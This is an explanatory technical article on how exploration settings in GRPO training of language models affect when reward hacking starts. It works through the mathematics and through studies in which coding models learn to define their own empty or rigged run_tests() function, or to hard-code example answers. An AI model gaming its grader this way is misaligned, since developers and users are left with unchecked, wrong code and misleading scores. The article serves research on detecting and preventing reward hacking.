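# Exploration and the discovery of reward exploits in reinforcement learning of language models

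## Reinforcement learning of language models, reward exploits and exploration

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict existing text, and many then train it further by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Programming problems suit this method well because a test suite can score attempts without a human.

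The score used in training only approximates what the developers want. A coding model can sometimes get full marks by tampering with its tests, and once such an attempt has scored well, further training makes it more common. Researchers call this reward hacking. Training can only reinforce what the model has already tried, so a method that makes it try a wider range of things should lead it to flaws in the scoring sooner. Developers still have good reason to want that wider range, because the model also has to find good solutions before training can strengthen them. Whether they can get the good solutions without the exploits depends on the details of training.

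### One training step

Much of that vocabulary comes from an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The "policy" in the name is the model under training, seen as a probability distribution over the responses it may give to a prompt. One step goes like this:

1. The training program draws a batch of prompts from a pool of tasks.
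2. For each prompt it samples a group of responses from the current policy. Each complete response (or complete sequence of actions, if the task calls for several) is a rollout.
3. A grader turns every rollout into a number, the reward. The grader may be a test suite, a program that checks answers, or a second model acting as judge.
4. The training program works out how each rollout's reward compares with the rewards of the other rollouts in its group.
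5. It adjusts the network's weights so that rollouts that beat their group become more probable and the others less so. The next step starts from the adjusted policy.

*DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 rollouts per prompt. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) trained a larger reasoning model with 32 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt, or 512 rollouts per step. The first version, R1-Zero, was trained for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts.

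The comparison in step 4 produces the group-relative advantage. For rollout $i$ in a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, it is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose a prompt has 16 rollouts, and the grader gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If eight pass, each pass has an advantage of +1 and each failure has −1. If only one passes, the mean drops to 0.0625 and the standard deviation to about 0.24 (dividing by 16, not 15), so the one success gets an advantage of about 3.9 and the fifteen failures get about −0.26 each. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias of the method, because a group that is nearly all right or nearly all wrong has a small standard deviation, which inflates the advantages. If all 16 rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the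 rewards for that prompt contribute nothing to the policy update. The version of the formula in *OR Else* (2026) includes a small positive constant to prevent division by zero in that case.

Earlier methods used a separate network, often about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO replaces this network with the average reward of a group of rollouts from the same prompt, so it needs many rollouts per prompt. A rollout's advantage therefore depends on the other rollouts in its group. The advantage formula has no term for how a rollout earned its reward.

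Every token in a rollout receives the rollout's advantage, whether or not that token had anything to do with the score. For each token the algorithm then maximises

$$\min\big(\rho\,A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

where $\rho$ is the token's probability under the adjusted policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the rollout. Because of the clip function, the algorithm gains nothing by pushing a rewarded token's probability up by more than a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ in one step. A further term, the KL penalty, charges the policy for drifting away from a reference copy of itself. Both act as brakes on whatever behaviour training has begun to strengthen, good or bad. They are not walls: DeepSeek's researchers replaced the reference copy with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the policy could travel a long way over a full run.

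### Exploits and loopholes

A reward exploit, or hack, is behaviour that earns the reward without doing the task as intended. For example, in *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained small coding models with GRPO on programming puzzles from LeetCode. The prompt says that a function called `run_tests()` will evaluate the solution, but it does not show the function. The model is supposed to write only a correct algorithm, but it can also define its own `run_tests()` in the answer, which the grader then calls instead. If that function checks nothing, the answer passes even when the solution is wrong.

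The reward in this set-up is 0.5 for code that compiles, plus 3 for code that passes either a hidden suite of test cases or the model's own `run_tests()`. A correct algorithm and a wrong algorithm with a fake test both earn 3.5 and get the same advantage.

The loophole here is that the grader runs a test function the model may have written. The exploit is writing that function. The loophole exists from the first step of training and may go unused for the whole run, but training can strengthen the exploit only after a rollout contains it. One loophole can also allow many exploits, such as writing an empty function or one that checks only a single easy case. Developers remove a loophole by repairing the grader. If they penalise one exploit without repairing the grader, the others remain available.

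In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) distinguish the true objective $r^*$, which nobody can measure directly, from the proxy reward $\tilde r$ that the grader computes. They define reward hacking as a shift in probability during training towards outputs that maximise $\tilde r$ while $r^*$ gets worse. Deng and colleagues use a broader definition, counting a rollout as a hack whenever its `run_tests()` would pass a placeholder solution that returns 0, would reject the reference solution, or is strictly weaker than the hidden suite. This applies even if the accompanying algorithm is correct, because they take the function to show intent to hack. Some of the hacks they count are therefore working programs with a bad test function, so a high hack rate does not necessarily mean that the model has stopped solving problems.

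DeepSeek's researchers chose rule-based rewards for R1-Zero, including test cases for code, because they had seen that neural reward models (networks trained to score responses) were susceptible to hacking in large-scale training. The `run_tests()` case shows that test suites can be exploited too. Wang and colleagues classify rewriting tests as exploitation of the environment. They distinguish it from exploiting surface features such as length, giving unfaithful reasoning for a right answer, and exploiting a judge's biases.

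### Exploration and entropy

GRPO samples its rollouts from the policy itself, so on its own it mostly strengthens or weakens behaviour the policy already produces fairly often. Exploration is the sampling of behaviour that the policy does not already favour. DeepSeek's researchers left out supervised fine-tuning, the usual stage of training on example responses, before R1-Zero's reinforcement learning because they suspected that human-defined reasoning patterns would limit what the model explored.

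Developers can raise exploration in several ways:

- They can sample more rollouts per prompt, which gives rare behaviour more chances to turn up.
- They can raise the sampling temperature, a number that divides the network's raw scores for the candidate tokens; higher values give unlikely tokens a better chance.
- They can add an entropy bonus, a term in the training objective that pays the policy for keeping its choices spread out.
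- They can write a prompt that asks for unusual approaches.

Extra rollouts sample more often from the same distribution, while the other methods change the distribution, which has drawbacks. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the researchers used a temperature of 1, which leaves the policy's probabilities unchanged, in the first stages of training. They lowered it to 0.7 for a later stage because higher values there produced incoherent text. Prompts can have strong effects too. In *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, models learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. Such a prompt goes much further than asking for variety because it names the behavior to look for.

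Entropy puts a number on how spread out the policy's choices are. At a given point in a response, call the prompt and all the tokens so far $s$, and let $a$ range over the possible next tokens. The token-level entropy is

$$H(s) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log \pi(a \mid s)$$

A policy's entropy at a given token, computed with natural logarithms, is 0 if the policy is certain of that token, 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely, and about 0.06 if the split is 99 to 1. Researchers average these values over all the tokens in a sample of rollouts to get one figure for the policy. The average includes every kind of variation, so a policy that keeps rewording its code comments can have fairly high entropy and still write the same algorithm each time.

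Entropy tends to fall during reinforcement learning, sometimes quickly. This is usually called entropy collapse, and *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of damage it does. Rollouts for the same prompt become nearly alike, so the policy stops finding new solutions. The rewards within a group also become alike, so the advantages carry little information.

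Hao and colleagues also derive how different updates change entropy. Entropy falls when training rewards a token the policy already favoured or penalises one it seldom chose, and rises when training rewards an unlikely token or penalises a favoured one. It collapses when the updates that lower it keep outweighing those that raise it. To check this, they trained one policy only on rewarded rollouts and another only on penalised rollouts. Entropy collapsed quickly in the first and stayed high throughout in the second. They describe outputs as correct or incorrect, but their derivation uses only the advantage, so a successful exploit counts as a correct output.

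### Hack rate, baseline frequency and onset

The hack rate $H_t$ is the share of rollouts sampled at training step $t$ that use an exploit. Measuring it requires a detector that distinguishes exploits from legitimate solutions, so the measured rate includes only exploits that someone knew to look for.

Baseline frequency is how often the policy produces the exploit before reinforcement learning starts. Researchers estimate it by sampling the policy many times before training and counting the exploits. A count of zero does not show that the exploit never occurs. If 1,000 samples contain no exploit, the true frequency could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), so the exploit could still grow during training. According to Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), an AI company's report on small training experiments, an exploit can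 grow only if the policy produces it with a probability above zero and the reward for it varies across rollouts. The second condition follows from the advantage formula, in which a reward that every rollout receives cancels out.

Onset is the training step at which the hack rate first reaches a stated threshold $\tau$:

$$t_\tau = \min\{t : H_t \geq \tau\}$$

Deng and colleagues set $\tau$ to one half and call the resulting onset $t_{50}$. If a run never reaches this threshold, they record its last step as the onset. A training method that avoids the exploit altogether therefore gets the same onset as one that reaches the threshold only at the last step.

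Onset is a better quantity to watch than the hack rate at the end of training. Once an exploit is common among the rewarded rollouts, each training step makes it more common, so two runs with very different onsets can finish with the same hack rate. Onset also shows how much useful training a developer can get out of a flawed environment by stopping in time. A developer can't predict onset from the baseline frequency alone. Deng and colleagues found that a policy with a higher baseline could reach onset later than one with a lower baseline, and that repeated runs of the same recipe gave different onsets, so they treat onset as a distribution.

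This matters more because developers cannot close every loophole before training begins. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that by spring 2026 "reward hacks and misconfigurations started outpacing our ability to filter or fix them". During a freeze that began in April and lasted about a month, the company flagged over 10 per cent of the environments in its production mix for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks.

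Comparing when hacking begins in different runs takes care, because the amount of exploration per training step can vary. With the same number of prompts per step, a run with 64 rollouts per prompt samples four times as much in each step as a run with 16. If hacking takes over at step 40 in the larger run and at step 80 in the smaller one, the larger run needed half as many steps but twice as many rollouts.

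## Why more exploration should find exploits sooner

Training can strengthen an exploit only after it appears in a rollout, and more exploration should make it appear sooner. How quickly the exploit then becomes more common depends largely on how often the policy also solves the task as intended. The numbers below that have no cited source are worked examples, not measurements from training runs.

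### Finding the exploit

Suppose each rollout contains a particular exploit with probability $p$, and each training step samples $N$ rollouts. The chance that a step contains no exploit is $(1-p)^N$, so the chance that it contains at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If the policy produces an exploit once in 10,000 rollouts, the chance of seeing it at least once in a step is 2.5 per cent with 256 rollouts and 9.7 per cent with 1,024. The first exploit appears after about 40 steps on average with 256 rollouts and after about 10 with 1,024. Deng and colleagues give this reason in words for why more rollouts per prompt can bring onset forward.

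Both waits come to about 10,000 rollouts. Extra rollouts per update fit more of the search between updates without making it more efficient. This matters because $p$ changes during the wait. Updates mostly strengthen other behaviour, which tends to leave less probability for something the policy has never tried. The run with more rollouts per update makes fewer updates before it has sampled 10,000 rollouts, so it searches a policy closer to the original one.

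The time a run takes to find the exploit would also vary widely by chance alone. At 256 rollouts per step, about one run in ten would find it within 4 steps, and one in ten would still not have found it after 90. This could explain some of the variation that Deng and colleagues saw between repeated runs of the same recipe.

The way a step divides its rollouts among prompts also matters a little. If only one prompt in a hundred allows the exploit, and the policy uses it in 1 per cent of rollouts on that prompt, the overall rate is again one in 10,000. A step with 64 prompts and 16 rollouts each then has a 9.1 per cent chance of finding the exploit. With 16 prompts and 64 rollouts each, the chance is 7.3 per cent, because the step is less likely to include a prompt that allows it.

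Long training runs can turn up very rare exploits. One with a steady frequency of one in a million would have appeared about five times in R1-Zero's training. Measuring such a frequency before training is much harder. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* tests importance sampling, which draws from a distribution where exploits are common and then corrects for the difference. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on exploits, then started the original model's responses with reasoning written by the copy. Early in training, the method still underestimated exploit rates by orders of magnitude.

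### Strengthening it

Take a group of $G$ rollouts in which $K$ pass, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The mean reward is $K/G$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{K(G-K)}/G$. The advantage of each pass is therefore

$$\frac{1-K/G}{\sqrt{K(G-K)}/G}=\frac{G-K}{\sqrt{K(G-K)}}=\sqrt{\frac{G-K}{K}}$$

and each failure gets $-\sqrt{K/(G-K)}$. Any two reward values give the same result, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale.

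$K$ counts exploits and honest solutions together. The table shows what happens to one exploit in a group of 16 as the number of honest solutions grows.

| Honest passes beside the exploit | Advantage of the exploit | Size of the group's update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.87 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 2.65 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 1.48 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 |

The last column uses a result from Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. They proved that a prompt's update points from the average failing rollout towards the average passing one, and that its multiplier is the standard deviation of the rewards in its group of rollouts. So although a lone success has a very large advantage, its group moves the policy only about half as much as an evenly split group.

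How strongly an update reinforces an exploit depends on the exploit's share of the positive side of that update. If the exploit is the only pass in its group, it gets the whole positive side. If the group also has eight honest passes, it gets a ninth. The exploit's advantage divided by the group size is 0.24 when it is the only pass, more than four times the 0.055 it gets alongside eight honest passes.

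Hard prompts favour exploits. If the policy rarely solves a problem, an exploit will usually be the only passing attempt in its group, and every failed honest attempt becomes less likely. If the policy solves the problem half the time, the same exploit is one of many passing attempts, and the honest solutions are reinforced along with it.

Other prompts may also offer little competition. In *Knapsack RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model with 256 prompts per step and 8 rollouts per prompt. In roughly the first 70 steps, the share of prompts on which every rollout failed peaked near 95 per cent. Those prompts contribute nothing to the update, so at the peak only about a dozen prompts per step were changing the policy. This was honest maths training, but an exploit that appeared then would make up a noticeable part of the update.

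To get more groups with both successes and failures, they moved rollouts from easy prompts to hard ones. A prompt that the policy solves 1 per cent of the time needs 229 rollouts for a 90 per cent chance of such a group, and their method gave some hard prompts up to 93. With a flawed grader, the same method would put the most rollouts, and so the most chances to find an exploit, on the prompts where exploits have the least competition from correct solutions.

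#### Lucky guesses as a test case

Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about guessing in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*. A policy that picks at random passes a four-option question a quarter of the time, and a lucky guess that is the only pass in a group of 16 gets the same advantage of 3.87 as a reasoned answer would. The problem also occurs outside multiple choice. In the maths dataset they examined, 56 per cent of the problems had answers from a small set. The answer to about a quarter was an integer between −10 and 10, which a random guess in that range hits about 5 per cent of the time.

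Wang, Basu and colleagues replaced GRPO's advantage with one whose size for a passing answer does not depend on how many other answers passed. A 0.5-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 36.6 per cent on eight maths benchmarks, compared with 34.2 per cent under GRPO. The gains were larger on most of the tests with small answer sets, but accuracy on one open-answer test, MATH-500, fell from 56.6 to 53.6 per cent. They measured accuracy and not the rate of guessing, so the result supports the mechanism only indirectly.

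#### Limits on amplification

A larger group is more likely to contain a rare exploit, but each update toward the exploit is smaller. If no honest rollout earns reward, the chance that a group contains the exploit is about $Gp$, and the update then has size $\sqrt{G-1}/G$. The average update per step is the product, $p\sqrt{G-1}$. Going from 16 to 64 rollouts per prompt doubles it, from $3.9p$ to $7.9p$, but takes four times as many rollouts. Larger groups should therefore make onset earlier when measured in steps, but may well make it later when measured in rollouts.

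The doubling comes from GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which a variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out. According to *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), leaving it out shrinks the advantage nearly threefold for a group of 8 and up to tenfold for groups between 64 and 128. Under Dr. GRPO, the average push on a rare exploit is $p(G-1)/G$, which barely changes between 16 and 64 rollouts. The exploit still appears sooner in larger groups, but on average it should not grow faster.

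Clipping also slows the growth of rare behaviour. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, point out that the upper clip allows bigger absolute increases for tokens that are already likely. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token at 50 per cent can rise to 60 in one step before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further, while a token at 1 per cent can rise only to 1.2. An exploit that needs three 1 per cent tokens can gain on all three, which makes it up to 1.73 times as likely per step. About 24 such steps would take it from one in a million to one in two. But most steps won't include the exploit while it is still rare, so we should expect a long period of little growth followed by fast growth. Growth can also be faster if an exploit learned on one prompt carries over to others, an effect that the simulator of Deng and colleagues includes.

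### Temperature

Extra rollouts don't change $p$, but a higher sampling temperature does. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises the ratio of any two tokens' probabilities to the power $1/T$.

If one token at some point in a response has a 99 per cent chance and another has 1 per cent, the odds of the rare token are 1 to 99. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 changes those odds to 1 to $99^{2/3}$, or about 1 to 21.4, a probability of 4.5 per cent. The probability of an exploit that needs three such choices rises from one in a million to about nine in 100,000. At 256 rollouts per step, the expected wait for it falls from roughly 3,900 steps to 44.

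That is near the top of the range developers use. *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026) describes a temperature of 1.0 as the default, 0.6 as exploitative and 1.2 as exploratory, and *Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (2026) treats 1.5 as extreme. The three-choice exploit is about ten times as common at 1.2 as at 1.0. At 0.6 its probability is about one in ten billion.

The example also overstates the benefit of high temperatures, because a real response contains many ordinary choices as well. Suppose the exploit takes 100 choices of the same 99-to-1 kind, and needs the unlikely token at three of them and the likely token at the other 97. At a temperature of 1, its probability is 0.38 in a million. At 1.5, the model picks the likely token at each ordinary choice only 95.5 per cent of the time, and the exploit's probability is 1.06 in a million, so the gain is less than threefold instead of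 ninety-fold. In a long program, extra randomness soon breaks the code around the exploit.

Experiments on honest tasks fit this picture of gains up to a point:

- The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compared temperatures of 0.6 and 1.0 on a 32-billion-parameter model. Training at 0.6 started with lower entropy and progressed more slowly. The report also warns that a temperature set too high produces more groups in which every answer is wrong.
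- *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found gains between 0.6 and 1.0 for both training methods it compared, but no reliable gain above 1.0.
- In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), higher-temperature rollouts late in training kept the policy from narrowing to a few kinds of response and supported further progress.

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained a model on simulated regulations from which they had removed the amendments that closed known historical loopholes, and counted how many of the loopholes it rediscovered. The average across three high-stakes environments was 70 per cent. Lowering the rollout temperature to 0.3 cut this to 57 per cent, the largest drop from any training-time defence they tried, which they attributed to less varied rollouts. Entropy regularisation (a term in the objective that acts on the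 policy's entropy) had little effect.

The drop is in the predicted direction but small. Lowering the temperature to 0.3 cuts a branch's chance of being sampled from 1 per cent to about two in ten million, so a loophole that depended on even one such branch should almost never have been found. Most of these loopholes were probably not rare to begin with, since sampling the same number of rollouts from the untrained model recovered 54 per cent of the historical loopholes across 32 environments, against 61 per cent with reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues measured how many loopholes the policy found, not how soon an exploit took over, so their result is more about discovery than onset.

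### When rollouts become alike

This only works if the policy keeps exploring. If entropy collapses until all the rollouts for a prompt are the same, a deterministic grader gives them all the same reward, and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. A judge model with some randomness in its scores could still give them different rewards, but the differences would be noise.

The effect of collapse on exploits depends on when the policy collapses. A policy that settles on honest solutions before trying the exploit may never find it, and one that settles on wrong answers finds neither the exploit nor the solution. A policy that settles after the exploit has become dominant keeps using it, because no rollout in the group earns a higher reward.

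Training can trap the policy in an exploit well before the rollouts become identical. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) describes how, as a group's success rate rises, the advantage of each success shrinks towards zero while the few remaining failures get large negative advantages. If a group has fifteen successful exploits and one honest attempt that fails, the honest attempt gets an advantage of −3.87. If the honest attempt passes, all sixteen rollouts have the same reward and it gets zero, so training doesn't reinforce it in either case.

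The rollouts in that last group behave differently but all get the same reward, so rewards can stop carrying information while entropy is still fairly high. Bay and Yearick give the chance that all $G$ rollouts in a group get the same reward as $q^G+(1-q)^G$, where $q$ is the probability that a rollout passes by any means. When $q$ is 99 per cent and groups have 16 rollouts, 85 per cent of groups are unanimous. On a dataset of 215,608 maths problems with recorded solve rates, they calculated that 44 per cent of groups of eight would be unanimous.

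### Exploration helps whichever behaviour is rarer

The formula for the chance of finding at least one exploit also gives the chance of finding at least one intended solution, and a lone success has the same advantage in either case. More exploration helps whichever of the two the policy produces less often.

Let $r$ be the odds of the exploit against the intended solution at a temperature of 1. Sampling at temperature $T$ changes these odds to $r^{1/T}$, so temperatures above 1 move them towards even. For example, a temperature of 1.5 changes odds of 1:100 to about 1:22, and odds of 100:1 to about 22:1. The formula is exact when a single token decides between the exploit and the solution, but only approximate over whole rollouts, because temperature rescales the probabilities separately at each token.

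Extra rollouts also mostly benefit the rarer behaviour, though they do not change how likely each behaviour is in a single rollout. Suppose the policy exploits the grader in 20 per cent of rollouts and solves the task in 0.1 per cent. A group of 16 rollouts contains an exploit 97 per cent of the time and a solution 1.6 per cent of the time. Increasing the group to 64 raises the chance of a solution to 6.2 per cent but barely changes the chance of an exploit.

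Whether the policy then moves to the solution depends on the rewards. If the solution and the exploit earn the same reward, they get the same advantage, and the exploit still appears far more often. Exploration can put the solution into the sample, but training won't favor it. If the solution earns more, training does favor it. For example, one solution with a reward of 2 among fifteen exploits with a reward of 1 gets an advantage of 3.87, and each exploit gets −0.26. Developers then have good reason to want more exploration, as with the query-rewriting agents in *SAGE* (2025) that had settled into copying their input. However, *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), a study of simple gridworld tasks, suggests that standard exploration fixes alone may not resolve such failures.

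The argument is weak when no behavior is rare, as when a policy has so few possible actions that there is little to discover. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) simulated such a policy and varied the number of rollouts from 2 to 10. More rollouts made training steadier but did not change its overall course.

### Predictions

The argument makes several predictions that training experiments can check:

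- If the exploit starts out rare, more rollouts per prompt should bring onset forward in steps. The gain should be much smaller, and may become a loss, when measured in total rollouts. If the exploit already appears in most early steps, extra rollouts should make little difference.
- Lower baseline frequency should delay onset and spread out the results of repeated runs, so a comparison that uses one run per setting could easily mislead.
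- For the same baseline frequency, onset should come sooner on tasks that the policy seldom solves.
- A moderately higher temperature should speed up onset where the exploit is rarer than the solution and slow it down where the exploit is more common. At very high temperatures both should suffer, because the policy stops writing working code.
- A policy that loses its entropy before it meets the exploit should reach onset late or never. Restoring entropy to a policy that has already settled on an exploit should help only if the intended solution earns a higher reward.

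## Overwriting the tests in 325 coding runs

Researchers have trained enough models on the `run_tests()` loophole to check several of these predictions. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, built the environment to compare ways of suppressing reward hacking. They wanted a small model to learn an exploit during training without being prompted or fine-tuned to cheat. A correct solution always earns full reward, so solving a problem correctly never earns less than cheating.

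### The original environment

The model is Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It works on medium and hard LeetCode problems with its step-by-step reasoning mode switched off. Each prompt gives an ordinary problem statement and names `run_tests()`, but doesn't hint that if the answer defines its own version, the grader will use it. The researchers think people who build coding environments could easily leave such a loophole open, for example by loading the tests before the model's code.

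A program also runs every answer against the real tests to detect hacks. It checks whether the answer defines `run_tests()` and, if so, whether the code passes that version. An answer that passes its own version but fails the real tests is a hack. Code that replaces the function but passes the real tests goes into a separate category, and so does code that fails even its own version. A run has "reward hacked" once hacks outnumber correct answers in a training step.

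Before reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in 0.09 per cent of its answers. The researchers trained it with GRPO for 200 steps, with 16 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt. In every run they observed, the model was hacking after about 80 to 100 steps. On held-out problems, the trained models hacked in 79 per cent of answers, and in another 14 per cent they solved the problem but still replaced the test function. The held-out prompts gave this function other names, such as `verify_answer`, so the models had not just memorised one name.

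The hacks were varied for such a small model. Some answers defined a test function that returned immediately. Others printed the results without checking them, or wrote wrong test cases to fit a wrong solution. To rule out a misunderstanding by the model, the researchers tried a prompt explaining that the function checks test cases and raises an error when one fails. The trained model still hacked, though only about 21 per cent of the time. They ran this variation only once, so the lower rate may be partly luck.

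The starting rate gives a rough estimate of how many of the 80 to 100 steps were spent finding the exploit. At 0.09 per cent, a step with 256 rollouts has a 21 per cent chance of containing a hack or an attempt, so the first should appear after about five steps. Training would then spend the remaining steps amplifying the exploit. But the 0.09 per cent includes failed attempts, which earn no extra reward. If only one in ten of those answers earned the extra reward, the first rewarded hack would take about 44 steps, roughly half the wait. More rollouts per step would help much more if rewarded hacks were that rare than if most attempts succeeded.

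Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, later ran the experiment again ten times, with a different random seed and 400 steps each time. The model hacked the reward in all ten runs.

Other people have had mixed results with the environment. One person reported that it worked, but part of their training data came from a model that already hacked, so their run can't show how soon a fresh model finds the exploit. Another ran the published code with no intervention and saw almost no hacking. One of the environment's developers asked for the run's files and offered to help debug it, but they did not identify a cause in their public exchange. The set-up could be at fault, but the result could also be chance. Even when ten runs out of ten hack, the true share of runs that don't hack could be as high as 26 per cent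 (at 95 per cent confidence).

### Google Research's runs

At Google Research, Deng and colleagues used the same loophole in a much larger set of experiments. They trained Qwen3-4B and the smaller Qwen3-0.6B in 325 GRPO runs covering 33 recipes. A recipe specifies the starting model, the prompts and their order, the learning rate and the number of rollouts. The runs totaled 75,399 training steps and more than 19.3 million rollouts, and took about 9,000 hours of computing on Nvidia A100 chips.

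Of these runs, 305 used the `run_tests()` loophole, with 992 LeetCode problems. The other 20 used a second loophole that the researchers call Lazy. The Lazy prompt asks for "the most minimalist" code that passes the examples in the problem statement, and the grader accepts any answer that passes them. A model can therefore hard-code the example answers and skip the algorithm. The reward is the same as in the `run_tests()` runs, except that passing the examples replaces passing the model's own test function.

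A Lazy answer counts as a hack only if it passes every visible example and none of the hidden tests. Under this strict definition, a sloppy algorithm that passes the examples and a few hidden tests earns the full reward but does not count as a hack.

The bar for hacking was lower in the original runs than the one-half threshold of Deng and colleagues. According to Wong and colleagues, the policy was solving about 35 per cent of problems when hacking broke out, so hacks could outnumber correct answers while making up little more than a third of all rollouts. But Deng and colleagues also count working programs that come with a rigged test function, which makes their onset earlier. The 80 to 100 steps of the original runs are therefore only a rough guide to onset in the larger set.

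### What moved the onset

#### Learning rate

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. It doesn't affect what the starting policy samples, so it mainly affects how fast training amplifies an exploit. The default in these runs was $7\times10^{-5}$, and in the recipe with $3\times10^{-5}$, hacking probably never reached half of the rollouts. The evidence for this is indirect. Any two groups of five runs of that recipe had exactly the same median onset, as we would expect if every run's last step was recorded as its onset.

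That fits a rough calculation in which amplification slows in proportion to the learning rate, which moves an onset at step 90 to step 210. The Qwen3-4B runs on this loophole averaged 193 steps. A lower learning rate also slows honest learning, so a later onset does not necessarily give the developer more useful training before the hacking starts.

#### Prompt order and difficulty

Deng and colleagues compared four simple ways of ordering the same prompts: at random, most hack-prone first, most hack-prone last, and easiest first. Putting easy prompts first is common in reinforcement learning, but here it led to earlier hacking than many of the alternatives. They attribute this to the hard prompts coming together late in training, when few correct answers compete with the exploit.

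Wong and colleagues found that easier problems made hacking less likely. They trained on three sets of 992 problems, of which the starting model solved 20, 38 and 49 per cent on average. Without any measures against hacking, all ten runs on the hardest set hacked. On the easiest set, six of ten did, and hacking began about 70 steps later. The lower number of hacking runs could be luck, since a difference that large would arise about 9 per cent of the time if difficulty had no effect, but the delay was statistically significant at the 0.1 per cent level.

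The two results are compatible. With an easier problem set, correct solutions compete more strongly with the exploit throughout training, while with an easy-first order they do so mainly at the start. Both results support the prediction that hacking takes over sooner on tasks the policy seldom solves. Wong and colleagues also extended the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps and saw only minor changes in hacking. This is evidence against the idea that easy problems only postpone hacking, at least under the learning-rate schedule they used, which lowered the rate over the run.

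#### Initial hack rate

Prime Intellect's experiments with planted keywords suggested that an exploit's starting frequency is a good predictor of when its onset occurs. In the coding runs, however, a higher starting frequency did not guarantee an earlier onset.

There are several possible reasons. The hack rate is an average over prompts, so it doesn't show when in the run the hack-prone prompts come up. It also includes attempts that fail to earn the reward, so two policies with the same hack rate may differ in how often their hacks succeed. And when a policy solves more problems, its exploits compete with more correct solutions for reinforcement.

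#### Random seeds

Runs of the same recipe differed a lot even though they shared the model, the settings and the order of prompts. Deng and colleagues ran each of eight Qwen3-4B recipes ten times. They then randomly split each recipe's ten runs into two groups of five, 100 times, and found that the groups' median onsets differed by 23.5 per cent on average.

The gap was 44.5 per cent for the recipe that put hack-prone prompts last and 27.4 per cent for the recipe that put them first. We would expect this if rare exploits have less predictable onsets, because putting the hack-prone prompts last makes the exploit rarer early on. But the gap was only 8.8 per cent for the easy-first order, so rarity isn't the only influence.

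### The simulator

A Qwen3-4B run costs about 49 A100 hours, so it would be expensive to compare many recipes with ten runs each. Deng and colleagues built a simulator, SimHack, which predicts onset without training the target model. It ignores the network's weights and tracks only how likely the policy is to give a correct answer, a hack or anything else on each prompt. It works like this:

1. The researchers sample the untrained target policy many times on every prompt (1,024 times for the `run_tests()` loophole) and turn the counts into starting probabilities. If a behaviour never appears, they give it a small positive probability.
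2. At each simulated step, the program takes the prompts that the recipe schedules and draws random counts of correct answers, hacks and other answers from the current probabilities.
3. It gives each drawn answer a reward and computes its group-relative advantage, as GRPO does.
4. It uses these advantages to update the probabilities on all prompts, including those not in the current step. Learned numbers set how much a hack on one prompt raises the chance of hacks on another.
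5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the end of the recipe. One hundred such simulations give a distribution of onsets.

The update works on log-odds relative to "other" answers. Let $z_{i,k}$ be the starting log-odds of behaviour $k$ on prompt $i$, where $k$ is a correct answer or a hack, and let $\Delta_{i,k}$ be the change that training has made so far. The current probability is

$$P_i(k)=\frac{e^{z_{i,k}+\Delta_{i,k}}}{1+\sum_j e^{z_{i,j}+\Delta_{i,j}}}$$

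where $j$ also runs over correct answers and hacks. At each step the program computes a change $g = A\,\Delta + b$, in which $A$ scales the drift that has already happened and $b$ adds a new push. Both depend on the answers drawn in that step. The program then smooths $g$ over recent steps, scales it by the recipe's learning rate and adds it to $\Delta$.

Deng and colleagues fitted the learned numbers to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, choosing the values that made the observed mix of behaviour at each step most likely. They then tested the fitted program on the eight Qwen3-4B recipes, all of which were held out.

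#### Accuracy

The simulator's median onset was off by 11.3 per cent on average, less than half the error of the five real runs. Its rank correlation with the real onsets across the recipes was 0.85, compared with 0.67 for the five real runs. A correlation of 1 would mean that the recipes were in exactly the right order.

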